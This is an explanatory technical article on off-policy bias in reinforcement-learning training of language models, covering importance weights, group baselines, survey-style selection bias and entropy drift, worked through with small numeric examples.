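# Off-policy bias from mixed, filtered and reused samples in language model reinforcement learning

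## What does a reinforcement learning update assume about its samples?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and other multi-step reasoning. The update is a statistical estimate from a sample of answers, and the usual formula for it is correct only if the answers come from the model being updated. Practitioners call training on-policy when this condition holds and off-policy when it does not (a "policy" is a model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs). Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the condition does not hold in a typical system. Off-policy bias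 is the resulting systematic error, which does not average out with more data.

The learner is the copy of the model whose parameters the update changes, and p denotes its probabilities. The sampler is the copy that generates the answers, together with its generation settings, and q denotes its probabilities. The probabilities p and q can differ even when both copies have the same parameters.

### From tokens to a gradient

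A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it takes the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

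p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A response of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so training has to work from samples.

The reward R(y) is the number that the scoring rule assigns to a response y. Much current work uses a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a scheme that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Such a reward has little noise, but correct answers may be rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that a verifiable reward usually captures only a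 narrow notion of quality.

Training should raise the expected reward J, which for one prompt is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all possible responses. Only p depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y) = E_p[R(y) s(y)]

where s(y) = ∇log p(y) is the score, the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more probable, and E_p is an average over responses drawn from p. This expression is the policy gradient. The estimate is simple: draw some responses, multiply each one's score by its reward, and average. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that, with one common learning rate, the average update is proportional to the true gradient.

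The last step, at the final equals sign, assumes that the responses are sampled from p. The factor p(y) drops out of the formula because each response already appears among the samples, on average, in proportion to p(y). If the responses are sampled from q instead, they appear in proportion to q(y), and the formula has no term to correct for the difference.

### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless, and when

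If the responses come from the learner, the average score is zero:

E_p[s(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)
= ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always add up to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers that of others, and under p these gains and losses balance. Subtracting any constant b from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, because the extra term is b times zero. The constant is called a baseline, and R − b is called the advantage. Williams's proof requires the baseline to be independent of the response being scored, though it may depend on the prompt.

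For example, suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.8, and a single parameter controls the split through the logistic function. The score of A is then 0.8 and the score of B is −0.2, so the average score is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. If A receives a reward of 1 and B receives 0, the true gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A baseline is used to reduce variance. Here, using the mean reward of 0.2 as the baseline reduces the variance of a one-draw estimate from 0.102 to 0.058. The mean is convenient but not the best choice, since a baseline of 0.8 would make every draw return exactly 0.16. Han and Hu give the general formula for the best baseline, which weights each reward by the squared size of its response's score. They argue that the mean may be far from optimal for language models because longer responses have larger scores and tend to receive higher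 rewards.

If a different sampler produces A half the time, the average score becomes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. When A and B both earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but without a baseline the average update is 0.3 toward A. When both earn −1, the update is the same size but toward B. Adding a constant to every reward should have no effect, but here it can reverse the direction of the average update.

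### Comparing responses within a group

For a language model the obvious baseline is the average reward on the prompt at hand, which nobody knows beforehand. Group-relative methods estimate it by drawing several responses to the same prompt, a group, and comparing them with each other. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied one such rule to language models under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. They treat the whole response as a single action. With G responses in the group, the baseline for each is the mean reward of the other G − 1:

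Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

The responses are independent draws, so this baseline meets Williams's condition.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

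DeepSeek used the group mean as the baseline to save computing resources. The usual method at the time computed its baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, and the group mean makes that network unnecessary. Each group contained 64 responses to the same question.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the independence condition but only rescales the advantage. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, where G is the number of responses in the group. With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO assigns the correct response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1/3, while subtracting the group mean gives 0.75 and −0.25. A proportionally larger learning rate makes the two identical. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which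 turns those numbers into about 1.73 and −0.58. Because this divisor varies from prompt to prompt, no single learning rate can undo the division.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the group-relative update without assuming a particular sampling distribution. This challenges the view of most practitioners that REINFORCE and GRPO are on-policy methods with little tolerance for off-policy data. Part of the disagreement is about the target, the quantity an estimate should equal. An update can differ from the gradient of the learner's expected reward and still be a sound step toward another objective, so a claim of bias means little unless the target is stated.

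### Weights, caps, masks and clips

The classical remedy for drawing from q instead of p is to multiply each response's contribution by its importance weight:

w(y) = p(y | x) / q(y | x)

In the two-answer example, A gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and B gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The average score returns to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0. Weighting works only if q is above zero wherever p is.

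A response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small discrepancies compound. If each of a thousand tokens has a weight of 1.01, the response's weight is about 21,000. Many systems therefore weight each token separately, by its own ratio p/q. Han and Hu stress that this has a different target from weighting the whole response. Token weights correct the choice of the next token at each prefix but leave the prefixes in the proportions in which the sampler visits them.

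Two common modifications keep extreme weights out of the update. The developer sets either a maximum weight C or an allowed range from l to u, and can apply either limit to tokens or to whole responses.

| Name | Factor that multiplies the score |
|---|---|
| Importance weight | w |
| Capped weight (truncated importance sampling, TIS) | the smaller of w and C |
| Masked weight (masked importance sampling) | w if l ≤ w ≤ u, otherwise 0 |

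Clipping is older and has a different form. It belongs to proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed so that a learner could make several passes over one batch. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the sampler drew it, and let A be its advantage. For each token PPO maximizes

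min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip replaces r by the nearer bound whenever r lies outside the two bounds, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. The gradient of this expression is r·A times the token's score, except in two cases, where it is zero: the advantage is positive and r already exceeds 1 + ε, or the advantage is negative and r has already fallen below 1 − ε. A token that has moved past a bound in the unrewarded direction still gets its full update.

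In the original PPO, one old copy of the model both generates the data and serves as the reference for clipping. Newer software can use a different copy for each. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, describes three sets of probabilities, which come from the copy that generated the data, the reference copy for clipping, and the model being trained.

### How real batches depart from the assumption

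A response's share of the batch is proportional to q(y) · k(y), where q(y) is the probability that the sampler generates it and k(y) is its inclusion probability, the chance that the training system then keeps it for the update. The policy gradient formula assumes that q equals p, the current policy's distribution, and that k is the same for every response. A changed proposal (q differs from p) violates the first assumption, and a changed selection (k varies across responses) violates the second.

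Decoding settings are the most obvious way to change the proposal distribution q. Sampling at temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, so temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Both give every other token a probability of zero. A batch may also pool responses from several temperatures or models, so that it has no single q.

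A sample's age also affects its proposal distribution. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating while the learner updates, so responses come from parameters that are already out of date. The number of updates in between is called the staleness. A survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes systems that allow a staleness of one update, others that allow four, and one whose developers report stable training at up to 128. In the AReaL system, a single response can begin under one set of parameters and end under the next. Replay deliberately stores old responses for reuse.

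Even with fresh parameters and plain sampling, q can differ from p. Most teams generate text with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron-LM. The two programs round and order their arithmetic differently, which causes a discrepancy called engine mismatch. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP at identical parameters. Some teams knowingly widen the gap by running the sampler at 8-bit or 4-bit precision.

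Systems can select which responses to train on after generating them. When all responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, and many systems discard the group. This happens often, and Gholipour and colleagues put the chance at 43% for a group of eight responses to a prompt that the learner solves nine times in ten. The PODS method generates a large batch and trains only on the subset whose rewards vary most. Other systems close the batch as soon as enough responses have finished, which favors short ones. Systems can also filter prompts before generating responses, which changes the mix of problems the learner trains on.

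A length limit can change both what the sampler produces, by stopping a response at 8,000 tokens, and what the system keeps, if the unfinished response is then thrown away. Replay also affects both, since the old responses come from earlier versions of the model and somebody has to choose which ones to reuse.

The sorting matters because a training system can in principle record q but can rarely record the inclusion probability k. Generation software can return each token's probability along with the token, which gives q. But k may depend on a response's reward, its length, or the outcomes of the other responses in its group, and the ratio p/q does not account for it. Survey statisticians have estimators for samples with unequal inclusion probabilities, but these require k or a good estimate of it.

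### Why teams accept the departures

Generation takes up much of the time in a synchronous training step. Gholipour and colleagues collect measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, more than 90%, while their own workloads, which have shorter responses, give 49% and 58%. In a synchronous system, processors that finish early sit idle until the longest response is done. AReaL's developers report 2.77 times the throughput from letting generation and training overlap, but the overlap makes the data stale. DeepScaleR, which began with a short length limit and raised it in stages, used about 3,800 GPU-hours, and its developers estimated that training at full length throughout would have taken 70,000.

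Engine mismatch has the same origin. Liu, Li and Fu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, attribute it to the push for faster generation. Making both programs perform identical computations would remove the mismatch, but it could cut throughput by orders of magnitude, according to *Taming the Tail* (2025).

Some shortcuts satisfy the assumption. In exact speculative decoding, a faster model proposes several tokens and the full model keeps only those consistent with its own distribution, which speeds up generation without changing q. Most filtering and selection methods have only the weaker assurance that test scores held up in the settings their developers tried. An early comparison suggests why such results need care. DeepSeek trained one model on correct responses from its starting version and another on correct responses from its current version. The two performed about equally well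 at first, and the model trained on current data pulled clearly ahead only later, once it had diverged from its starting version.

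## When does unequal selection bias an estimate, and when can weights repair it?

Samples that over-represent some members of a population are an old problem in survey statistics. A telephone poll that reaches pensioners more easily than students will give a biased estimate of the vote if the two groups vote differently and the analyst doesn't correct for the imbalance.

A training batch has the same problem. Its population is every response the learner could give to a prompt, each counted in proportion to its probability p. The value of interest is g(y), the contribution of response y to the update, which is its advantage times its score. The population mean of g is the policy gradient, which the training system estimates from the batch.

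### Biased relative to which target?

Bias is measured against a target, so the same batch can be biased for one purpose and unbiased for another. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) similarly defines data quality only for a particular study and method of analysis. For example, if a web survey takes a random sample of internet users, its estimate is unbiased for internet users but not necessarily for the whole population. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) notes that 54% of households in the European Union had internet access in 2007.

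In reinforcement learning, the usual target is the gradient of the learner's expected reward on the developer's chosen prompts, with plain sampling at temperature 1. Other targets are legitimate, and a developer who will deploy the model at a low temperature may care more about expected reward at that temperature. Some proofs of unbiasedness also concern a target other than expected reward. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, update the learner on a random subset of tokens and prove that the result is unbiased for the gradient of the full GRPO loss. That loss includes clipping and division by the group's standard deviation, so the proof does not show that the update follows the gradient of expected reward.

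Unless another target is named, "bias" below means a departure from the gradient of the learner's expected reward.

### One prompt, three answers

In a small example, a learner can give three answers to one prompt. Answer A is wrong and has probability 0.6. Answers B and C are correct, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The expected reward J is therefore 0.4.

The learner's parameters are three logits, one per answer. A logit is the raw number that a model assigns to an option before the softmax function turns all the numbers into probabilities, and raising an option's logit makes that option more likely. When the sampler draws answer j, the score for j's own logit is 1 − pⱼ. When it draws any other answer, the score for j's logit is −pⱼ. Averaging reward times score over the three answers gives the expected update for each logit:

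expected update of logit j = pⱼ (Rⱼ − J)

For A this is 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24. For B it is 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18, and for C it is 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06. The true update moves probability from the wrong answer to both correct ones, and B gains three times as much as C because it is three times as likely.

| Answer | Learner probability p | Reward | True expected update | Contribution g to the logit of C |
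|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.18 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.06 | 0.54 |

The last column uses a fixed baseline of 0.4 and shows how much each draw adds to the logit of C. Drawing A raises the logit slightly, because the update takes probability from A and shares it among the other answers. Drawing B lowers it slightly, and drawing C raises it a lot. The average is 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.06, as it should be, but nearly all of it comes from C, which appears on average once in ten draws.

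### How selection shifts an average

Suppose the sampler matches the learner, and the training system then keeps each response y with probability k(y), independently of the others. The average of g over the kept responses is E[kg]/E[k]. Since E[kg] = E[k]E[g] + Cov(k, g), where Cov is the covariance, the error is

mean of g over kept responses − E[g] = Cov(k, g) / E[k]

Bethlehem gives this formula for web surveys in which people choose whether to take part, with the average chance of participation in the denominator. Meng derives a version for any finite dataset, however it was collected, by replacing the probability k with a record of who is in the data. This version is an algebraic identity and needs no assumptions about probability.

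Suppose a time limit removes answer C, a long solution, half the time and never removes A or B, so E[k] = 0.95. For the logit of C, the covariance of k and g is −0.024, so the average update is off by −0.024/0.95, or about −0.025, which makes it 0.035 instead of 0.06. The average update to the logit of B is 0.199 instead of 0.18. B and C are both correct, but the filter shifts part of the update from C, the slower one, to B, the faster one.

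The formula also shows that selection leaves the average unbiased exactly when k and g are uncorrelated. Discarding half the responses at random, for example, reduces precision but adds no bias. Selection that is uncorrelated with reward can still bias the estimate, however. Suppose the system also discards one in eight of the wrong answers, so that it keeps A with probability 0.875, B with probability 1 and C with probability 0.5. The share of correct answers stays at 0.4, and A's logit receives its true update of −0.24. But the updates to B's and C's logits are biased, at 0.206 and 0.034 respectively. Comparing pass rates before and after the filter would not reveal this bias.

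The maximum possible bias grows with the share of samples the system discards. Bethlehem shows that the largest possible error, in standard deviations of the variable, is √(1/E[k] − 1). This is 0.65 for a survey with a 70% response rate and 8.61 for a Dutch web survey that reached about 1.3% of adults, although 170,000 people answered it. A training system that keeps one response in four could be off by up to 1.73 standard deviations of g. These are worst cases, in which selection is perfectly correlated with the variable.

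A larger sample does not reduce the error, since the number of responses is not in the formula. In Meng's best-known example, the 2016 US presidential election, survey data suggested a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even a correlation that small makes the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. In the three-answer example with the time limit, the bias in C's update equals the random error at about 26 kept responses. Beyond that point, more responses mostly reduce the random error and leave the bias in place.

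#### Informative selection

Survey statisticians call selection informative when a unit's chance of selection still depends on the value under study after the analyst accounts for everything recorded about the unit. Whether an answer meets the time limit depends on the answer, but if only its length matters and the system records length, the analyst can weight each length class to restore its original share. Bethlehem describes this method, called post-stratification, for surveys. It removes the bias if, within each class, those who took part do not differ on average from those who did not. He adds that survey researchers seldom have variables good enough for this.

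Developers of language models can often measure selection bias that pollsters cannot. According to Meng, a sample contains no direct information about its own selection bias, because everyone in it was selected. A pollster, for example, never learns how the people who hung up would have voted. But a training system that generates sixteen responses and discards twelve has held all sixteen in memory, usually with their rewards. A developer could log them, calculate g for the discarded ones on a few test batches, and measure the covariance directly. This does not work for responses that the system cut off before they were finished, because they never received a proper reward.

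### Weighting by inverse probability

The standard repair comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. For a population of N units with values Yᵢ, where unit i has probability πᵢ of entering the sample, their estimate of the population mean is

(1/N) · Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sampled units

Unit i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and, if selected, adds Yᵢ/πᵢ to the estimate. It therefore adds Yᵢ on average, which makes the estimate of the total unbiased. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, explain that the weight 1/πᵢ is usually interpreted as the number of units that the sampled unit represents. For example, a sampled person who had a 1 in 200 chance of selection represents 200 people.

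The method requires every unit's selection probability to be known and greater than zero. The second requirement is called positivity. The time limit meets both requirements if the developer knows that C survives half the time. Each surviving C then counts twice, its average contribution returns to 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.54 = 0.054, and the logit of C gets its full 0.06. Weights can therefore repair informative selection, even by a filter that depends heavily on reward, as long as the filter's probabilities are known and positive.

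If the filter removes C every time, weights cannot correct the bias. Bethlehem gives a separate formula for the bias from units that a survey never covers, which is the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered means. The covered answers, A and B, contribute 0.0067 on average to the logit of C, while C itself contributes 0.54. With an uncovered share of 0.1, the bias is 0.1 × (0.0067 − 0.54) = −0.053, which removes almost the whole update. Weights could change the balance between A and B, but they cannot restore C's contribution because there are no samples of C to weight. That contribution has to come from new samples or from an assumption about what C would have earned.

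The same batch can give an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient for a model that can only answer A or B. If the system uses the mean reward of the kept answers, 1/3, as its baseline, the expected updates match that gradient: −0.222 for A, +0.222 for B and 0 for C. A developer who also plans to block C in deployment might want this update.

#### Dividing by the weights instead of the count

An unbiased estimator can give absurd estimates. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells the statistician Debabrata Basu's story of a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The owner would like to weigh Sambo, an elephant of typical size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on choosing at random, giving Sambo a 99% chance and splitting the remaining 1% equally among the other 49 elephants. If Sambo is chosen,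 the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's weight is 100/99 times Sambo's weight, hardly more than a single elephant. If Jumbo, the largest, is chosen, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Averaged over the random choice, the estimates equal the true total, but every individual estimate is useless.

Jaroslav Hájek's answer was to divide by the sum of the weights:

Σ (Yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ)

With one elephant, the sampling weight cancels, and the estimated total is 50 times that elephant's measured body weight. The formula doesn't require the population size, and it requires the inclusion probabilities only up to a common factor. Pfeffermann (2007), in *Comment*, calls this kind of weighted mean the common estimator in survey work. Datta and Polson say it has the lower variance in three situations: when the values lie close to their mean, when the sample size varies by chance, and when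 units with large values have small inclusion probabilities. All three can occur in a training batch. For example, the number of responses that pass a filter usually varies, and a rare correct solution can have a large contribution but a small chance of selection.

Normalizing the weights introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. In a sample of one, the weight is divided by itself and corrects nothing. The bias still matters for small groups of responses, as the example below shows for groups of eight.

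### Importance weights are the same idea

Horvitz and Thompson's weights deal with a changed selection k. Importance weights, p/q, deal with a changed sampler q. In both cases the weight divides by the rate at which a response reaches the batch. Meister, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search*, make the connection explicit for language models. They draw a set of different texts from a model, without repeats, and weight each text by its model probability divided by its chance of entering the set. That chance takes the place of the sampler's probability in importance sampling. If a response comes from a sampler q and then passes a filter with probability k, the full weight is

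w(y) = p(y) / ( q(y) · k(y) )

up to a constant factor, which Hájek's division removes.

Running the sampler in the three-answer example at temperature 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides the results by their sum, 0.46.

| Answer | Learner p | Sampler q at temperature 0.5 | Exact weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.783 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.196 | 1.53 |
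| C | 0.1 | 0.022 | 4.6 |

The sampler draws C about once in 46 responses instead of once in ten, and each C gets a weight of 4.6. Multiplying each sampler probability by its weight recovers the learner's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the weighted average of any quantity equals its average under the learner. The contributions to the logit of C again add up to 0.024 − 0.018 + 0.054 = 0.06, and the totals for the other two logits return to −0.24 and +0.18. With exact weights, a constant baseline again adds no bias.

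These figures are averages over many batches when the system divides by the number of responses. If it divides by the sum of the weights instead, the average update for C's logit is 0.046 in groups of eight, about a quarter too small, and about 0.058 with 100 responses. Meister and colleagues remark that the lower variance is often worth the bias. This is reasonable for large batches but less obviously right for groups of eight.

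#### When the weights themselves are wrong

Weights are exact only when the probabilities are known exactly. If a developer has to estimate a filter's keep probability k, the weight 1/k̂ is biased even when k̂ is unbiased, because the average of 1/k̂ is larger than one divided by the average of k̂. The problem is worst for rare outcomes. Meister and colleagues note that an estimate from repeated sampling will often be zero for a rare text, which leaves its weight undefined. If the estimate is positive but too small, that one response can dominate the batch, a weakness of Horvitz–Thompson weights that Meng also stresses.

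Importance weighting can still be biased when training reuses old responses. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weighting is unbiased only if the learner's current parameters are statistically independent of those responses. Ordinary training breaks this independence because earlier updates used the responses. Suppose the sampler draws one answer and the learner takes one step on it. An observer could then tell from the logits which answer was drawn. Given the new parameters, the old answer is no longer a random draw from the old distribution, and the ratio p/q does not correct for that. Montenegro and colleagues bound this bias together with the one that their modified weights introduce, and prove that reusing old data can still reduce the number of new samples that training needs.

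### What weights cost

Weighting removes bias by giving a few responses large weights, which raises the variance. The usual way to compare the two is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, so an unbiased estimator can still have a large error. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) discusses an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence that varies so much that it is sometimes negative, even though the true divergence cannot be.

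In the time-limit example, ignoring the filter gives C's logit a bias of −0.025, and doubling the weight of each surviving C removes it. But the weighted average has a smaller mean squared error than the unweighted average only when a batch has more than about 60 generated responses. Survey statisticians make the same trade-off when they raise very small inclusion probabilities to a minimum, as *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* does. Capping importance weights is the equivalent in reinforcement learning.

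But the mean squared error of a single batch probably understates the harm from bias. A survey produces one estimate, while training adds up thousands. Random errors partly cancel across updates, but bias accumulates because a filter that holds back C in one batch will hold it back in the next.

#### The effective sample size

The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple measure of the cost. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling method, divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of units. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, gives Kish's approximation for weighted samples, which is 1 plus the relative variance of the weights (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Dividing the number of responses n by this gives the effective sample size:

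effective sample size = n / (1 + relative variance of w) = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

At temperature 0.5 the average weight is 1, so the design effect equals the average squared weight, which is 0.783 × 0.77² + 0.196 × 1.53² + 0.022 × 4.6² = 1.38. An estimate from 100 weighted responses is therefore about as precise as one from 72 responses sampled from the learner itself.

That loss seems modest, but it applies to a single choice. As Montenegro and colleagues note, the variance of the importance weights equals the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Here it is 0.38, so the average squared weight is 1.38. If a response consists of ten independent choices like this one, the average squared weight is 1.38¹⁰, or about 25, and a hundred responses give about as much information as four unweighted ones. Real responses are much longer, although most of their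 tokens are nearly certain and add little to the variance.

### What the effective sample size misses

Kish's approximation assumes that the weights are unrelated to the variable of interest. Spencer points out that in this case an unweighted average would do as well or better, so the formula is most reliable when nobody needs the weights. In policy gradients the two are often related, because the largest weights belong to answers that the sampler rarely produces, and these can have the largest scores. For the three-answer example one can calculate the actual increase in variance, relative to sampling from the learner, with a baseline of 0.4:

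| Logit | Kish's approximation | Dividing by the number of responses | Dividing by the sum of the weights (large batches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.38 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.38 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| C | 1.38 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

The approximation is too high in every case. For the logit of C, it counts a hundred responses as 72, but they are worth only 21 to 24. Hájek's division reduces the variance most for A's logit, because all three answers push that logit down by fairly similar amounts. Most of the extra variance therefore comes from random changes in the total weight, which the division removes.

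The effective sample size also does not account for answers missing from the sample. At temperature 0.5, 84% of groups of eight contain no C, compared with 43% when the learner generates the samples. A group with six A's and two B's has an effective sample size of 7.1. If a C replaces one B, the effective sample size falls to 4.3, even though only the group with the C provides direct evidence about that answer. A system that discarded batches with a low effective sample size would therefore tend to discard those containing the rare correct answer, which would introduce a new case of informative selection.

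If the sampler can never produce C, the measure does not detect that C is missing. A sampler that gives A two thirds of the time and B one third produces a weight of 0.9 for both, and because the weights are equal, the formula gives 100 effective responses out of 100. The problem still shows in the average weight, which is 0.9 instead of 1. The shortfall is exactly the learner's probability of C, but dividing by the sum of the weights hides it. A developer who records the raw average can see that a tenth of the learner's distribution is missing, but not whether the missing answers were right or wrong.

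## What happens when responses are drawn at another temperature or from a shortened token list?

When the sampler in the three-answer example runs at temperature 0.5, exact weights restore the true update. If the system leaves the weights out and subtracts the group mean, the expected update is instead

expected update of logit j = qⱼ (Rⱼ − mean reward under q)

apart from the usual factor (G − 1)/G. The sampler answers correctly only 22% of the time, so B's logit gets 0.196 × 0.783 = +0.153 and C's gets 0.022 × 0.783 = +0.017.

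| Answer | Reward | True update | Temperature 0.5, no baseline | Temperature 0.5, group mean | Only A and B sampled, group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.24 | −0.130 | −0.170 | −0.222 |
| B | 1 | +0.18 | +0.130 | +0.153 | +0.222 |
| C | 1 | +0.06 | 0.000 | +0.017 | 0 |

With the group mean as the baseline, both correct answers still gain, but the common one gains nine times as much as the rare one instead of three times. Without a baseline, C gains nothing even though it receives the full reward.

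The group-mean update at temperature 0.5 is exactly half the gradient of expected reward for a model sampled at that temperature, so it points in the right direction for a developer who will deploy the model at 0.5. Compared with the usual target, it favors the correct answer that the model is already more likely to give.

### Drift and signal

The two columns for temperature 0.5 differ by a term that does not depend on which answer was right. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this term at a single prefix. Let R be the reward or advantage of a response that passes through the prefix, and s the score of the next token. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

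E_q[R s] = E_q[R] · E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

The covariance term, the signal, links particular tokens to particular rewards. The other term, the drift, depends on the rewards only through their mean. For the logit of token v, the expected score is q_v − p_v. The drift therefore moves the learner toward the sampler when the mean reward is positive and away from it when the mean reward is negative. The drift is zero if the sampler matches the learner or the mean reward is zero.

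In the example, the mean reward without a baseline is 0.217, and q − p is +0.183 for A, −0.104 for B and −0.078 for C. Multiplying the mean reward by q − p gives the drift, which is +0.040 for A, −0.023 for B and −0.017 for C. The group-mean column of the table gives the signal. For C, the signal is +0.017, which happens to cancel the drift.

Subtracting the group mean removes the drift here because the response is a single choice, so the prompt is its only prefix. A real response has thousands of prefixes, and the group mean centers the rewards only at the first. Suppose half the responses open with a sound plan and always succeed, while the other half open with a flawed plan and always fail. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The next word is a stylistic choice that has no effect on the reward. The learner gives "so" a probability of 0.8 and "hence" 0.2.

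There is nothing to learn from this word, and with exact sampling its average update is zero after either plan. But at temperature 0.5, the sampler picks "so" 94.1% of the time. The average update to the logit of "so" is then 0.5 × 0.141 = +0.07 after the sound plan and −0.07 after the flawed one. These updates sum to zero but apply to different prefixes, so the learner comes to favor its usual words more strongly after good openings and less strongly after bad ones.

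Group centering reduces drift but does not eliminate it. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle while adding a small fixed error to the sampler's parameters. Of three reward schemes, rewards of 1 and 0 gave the least stable training and group-centered rewards the most stable.

### Which way drift moves entropy

Entropy, H = −Σ p_v log p_v, measures how evenly the learner spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Developers monitor it because a model with very low entropy keeps producing the same answers and stops exploring, while a model with very high entropy writes degraded text. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove whether entropy drifts up or down when the sampler doesn't match the learner.

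Raising the logit of token v lowers the entropy at the rate u_v = p_v (log p_v + H), which is positive for tokens with a probability above e^(−H) and negative for those below. Now give every token at a prefix the same advantage c. With learning rate η, the expected change in the logits is ηc(q − p), so to first order the entropy changes by

−ηc Σ (q_v − p_v) u_v = −ηcδ

Wang and colleagues call the sum δ the sharpness gap. Under the sign law, δ is positive for every sampler sharper than the learner and negative for every flatter one. A sampler is sharper if the ratio q/p never falls as p rises, which holds for top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1. It is flatter if the ratio never rises, which holds for temperatures above 1. The proof first covers samplers that keep only the most probable tokens, then writes any sharper sampler as a weighted mixture of these. This is enough because δ is linear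 in q.

In the three-answer example, δ is 0.063 at temperature 0.5, 0.026 when the sampler can produce only A and B, and −0.046 at temperature 2. A positive constant advantage therefore lowers entropy under a sharper sampler, and a negative one raises it. A flatter sampler reverses both effects. A sampler that combines a temperature above 1 with top-k or top-p is neither sharper nor flatter, so the sign of δ depends on the learner's probabilities at that prefix.

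### The net advantage of a group

The advantages within a group sum to zero, so a constant advantage might seem impossible. It arises from differences in length. Many training losses give every token the same weight, which makes a response of 2,000 tokens count twice as much as one of 1,000. The relevant average is then the net advantage, in which Lᵢ is the length of response i:

N = Σ LᵢAᵢ / Σ Lᵢ = Cov(R, L) / mean length

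The second expression holds for a group-mean baseline. Long responses fail more often, so N is usually negative.

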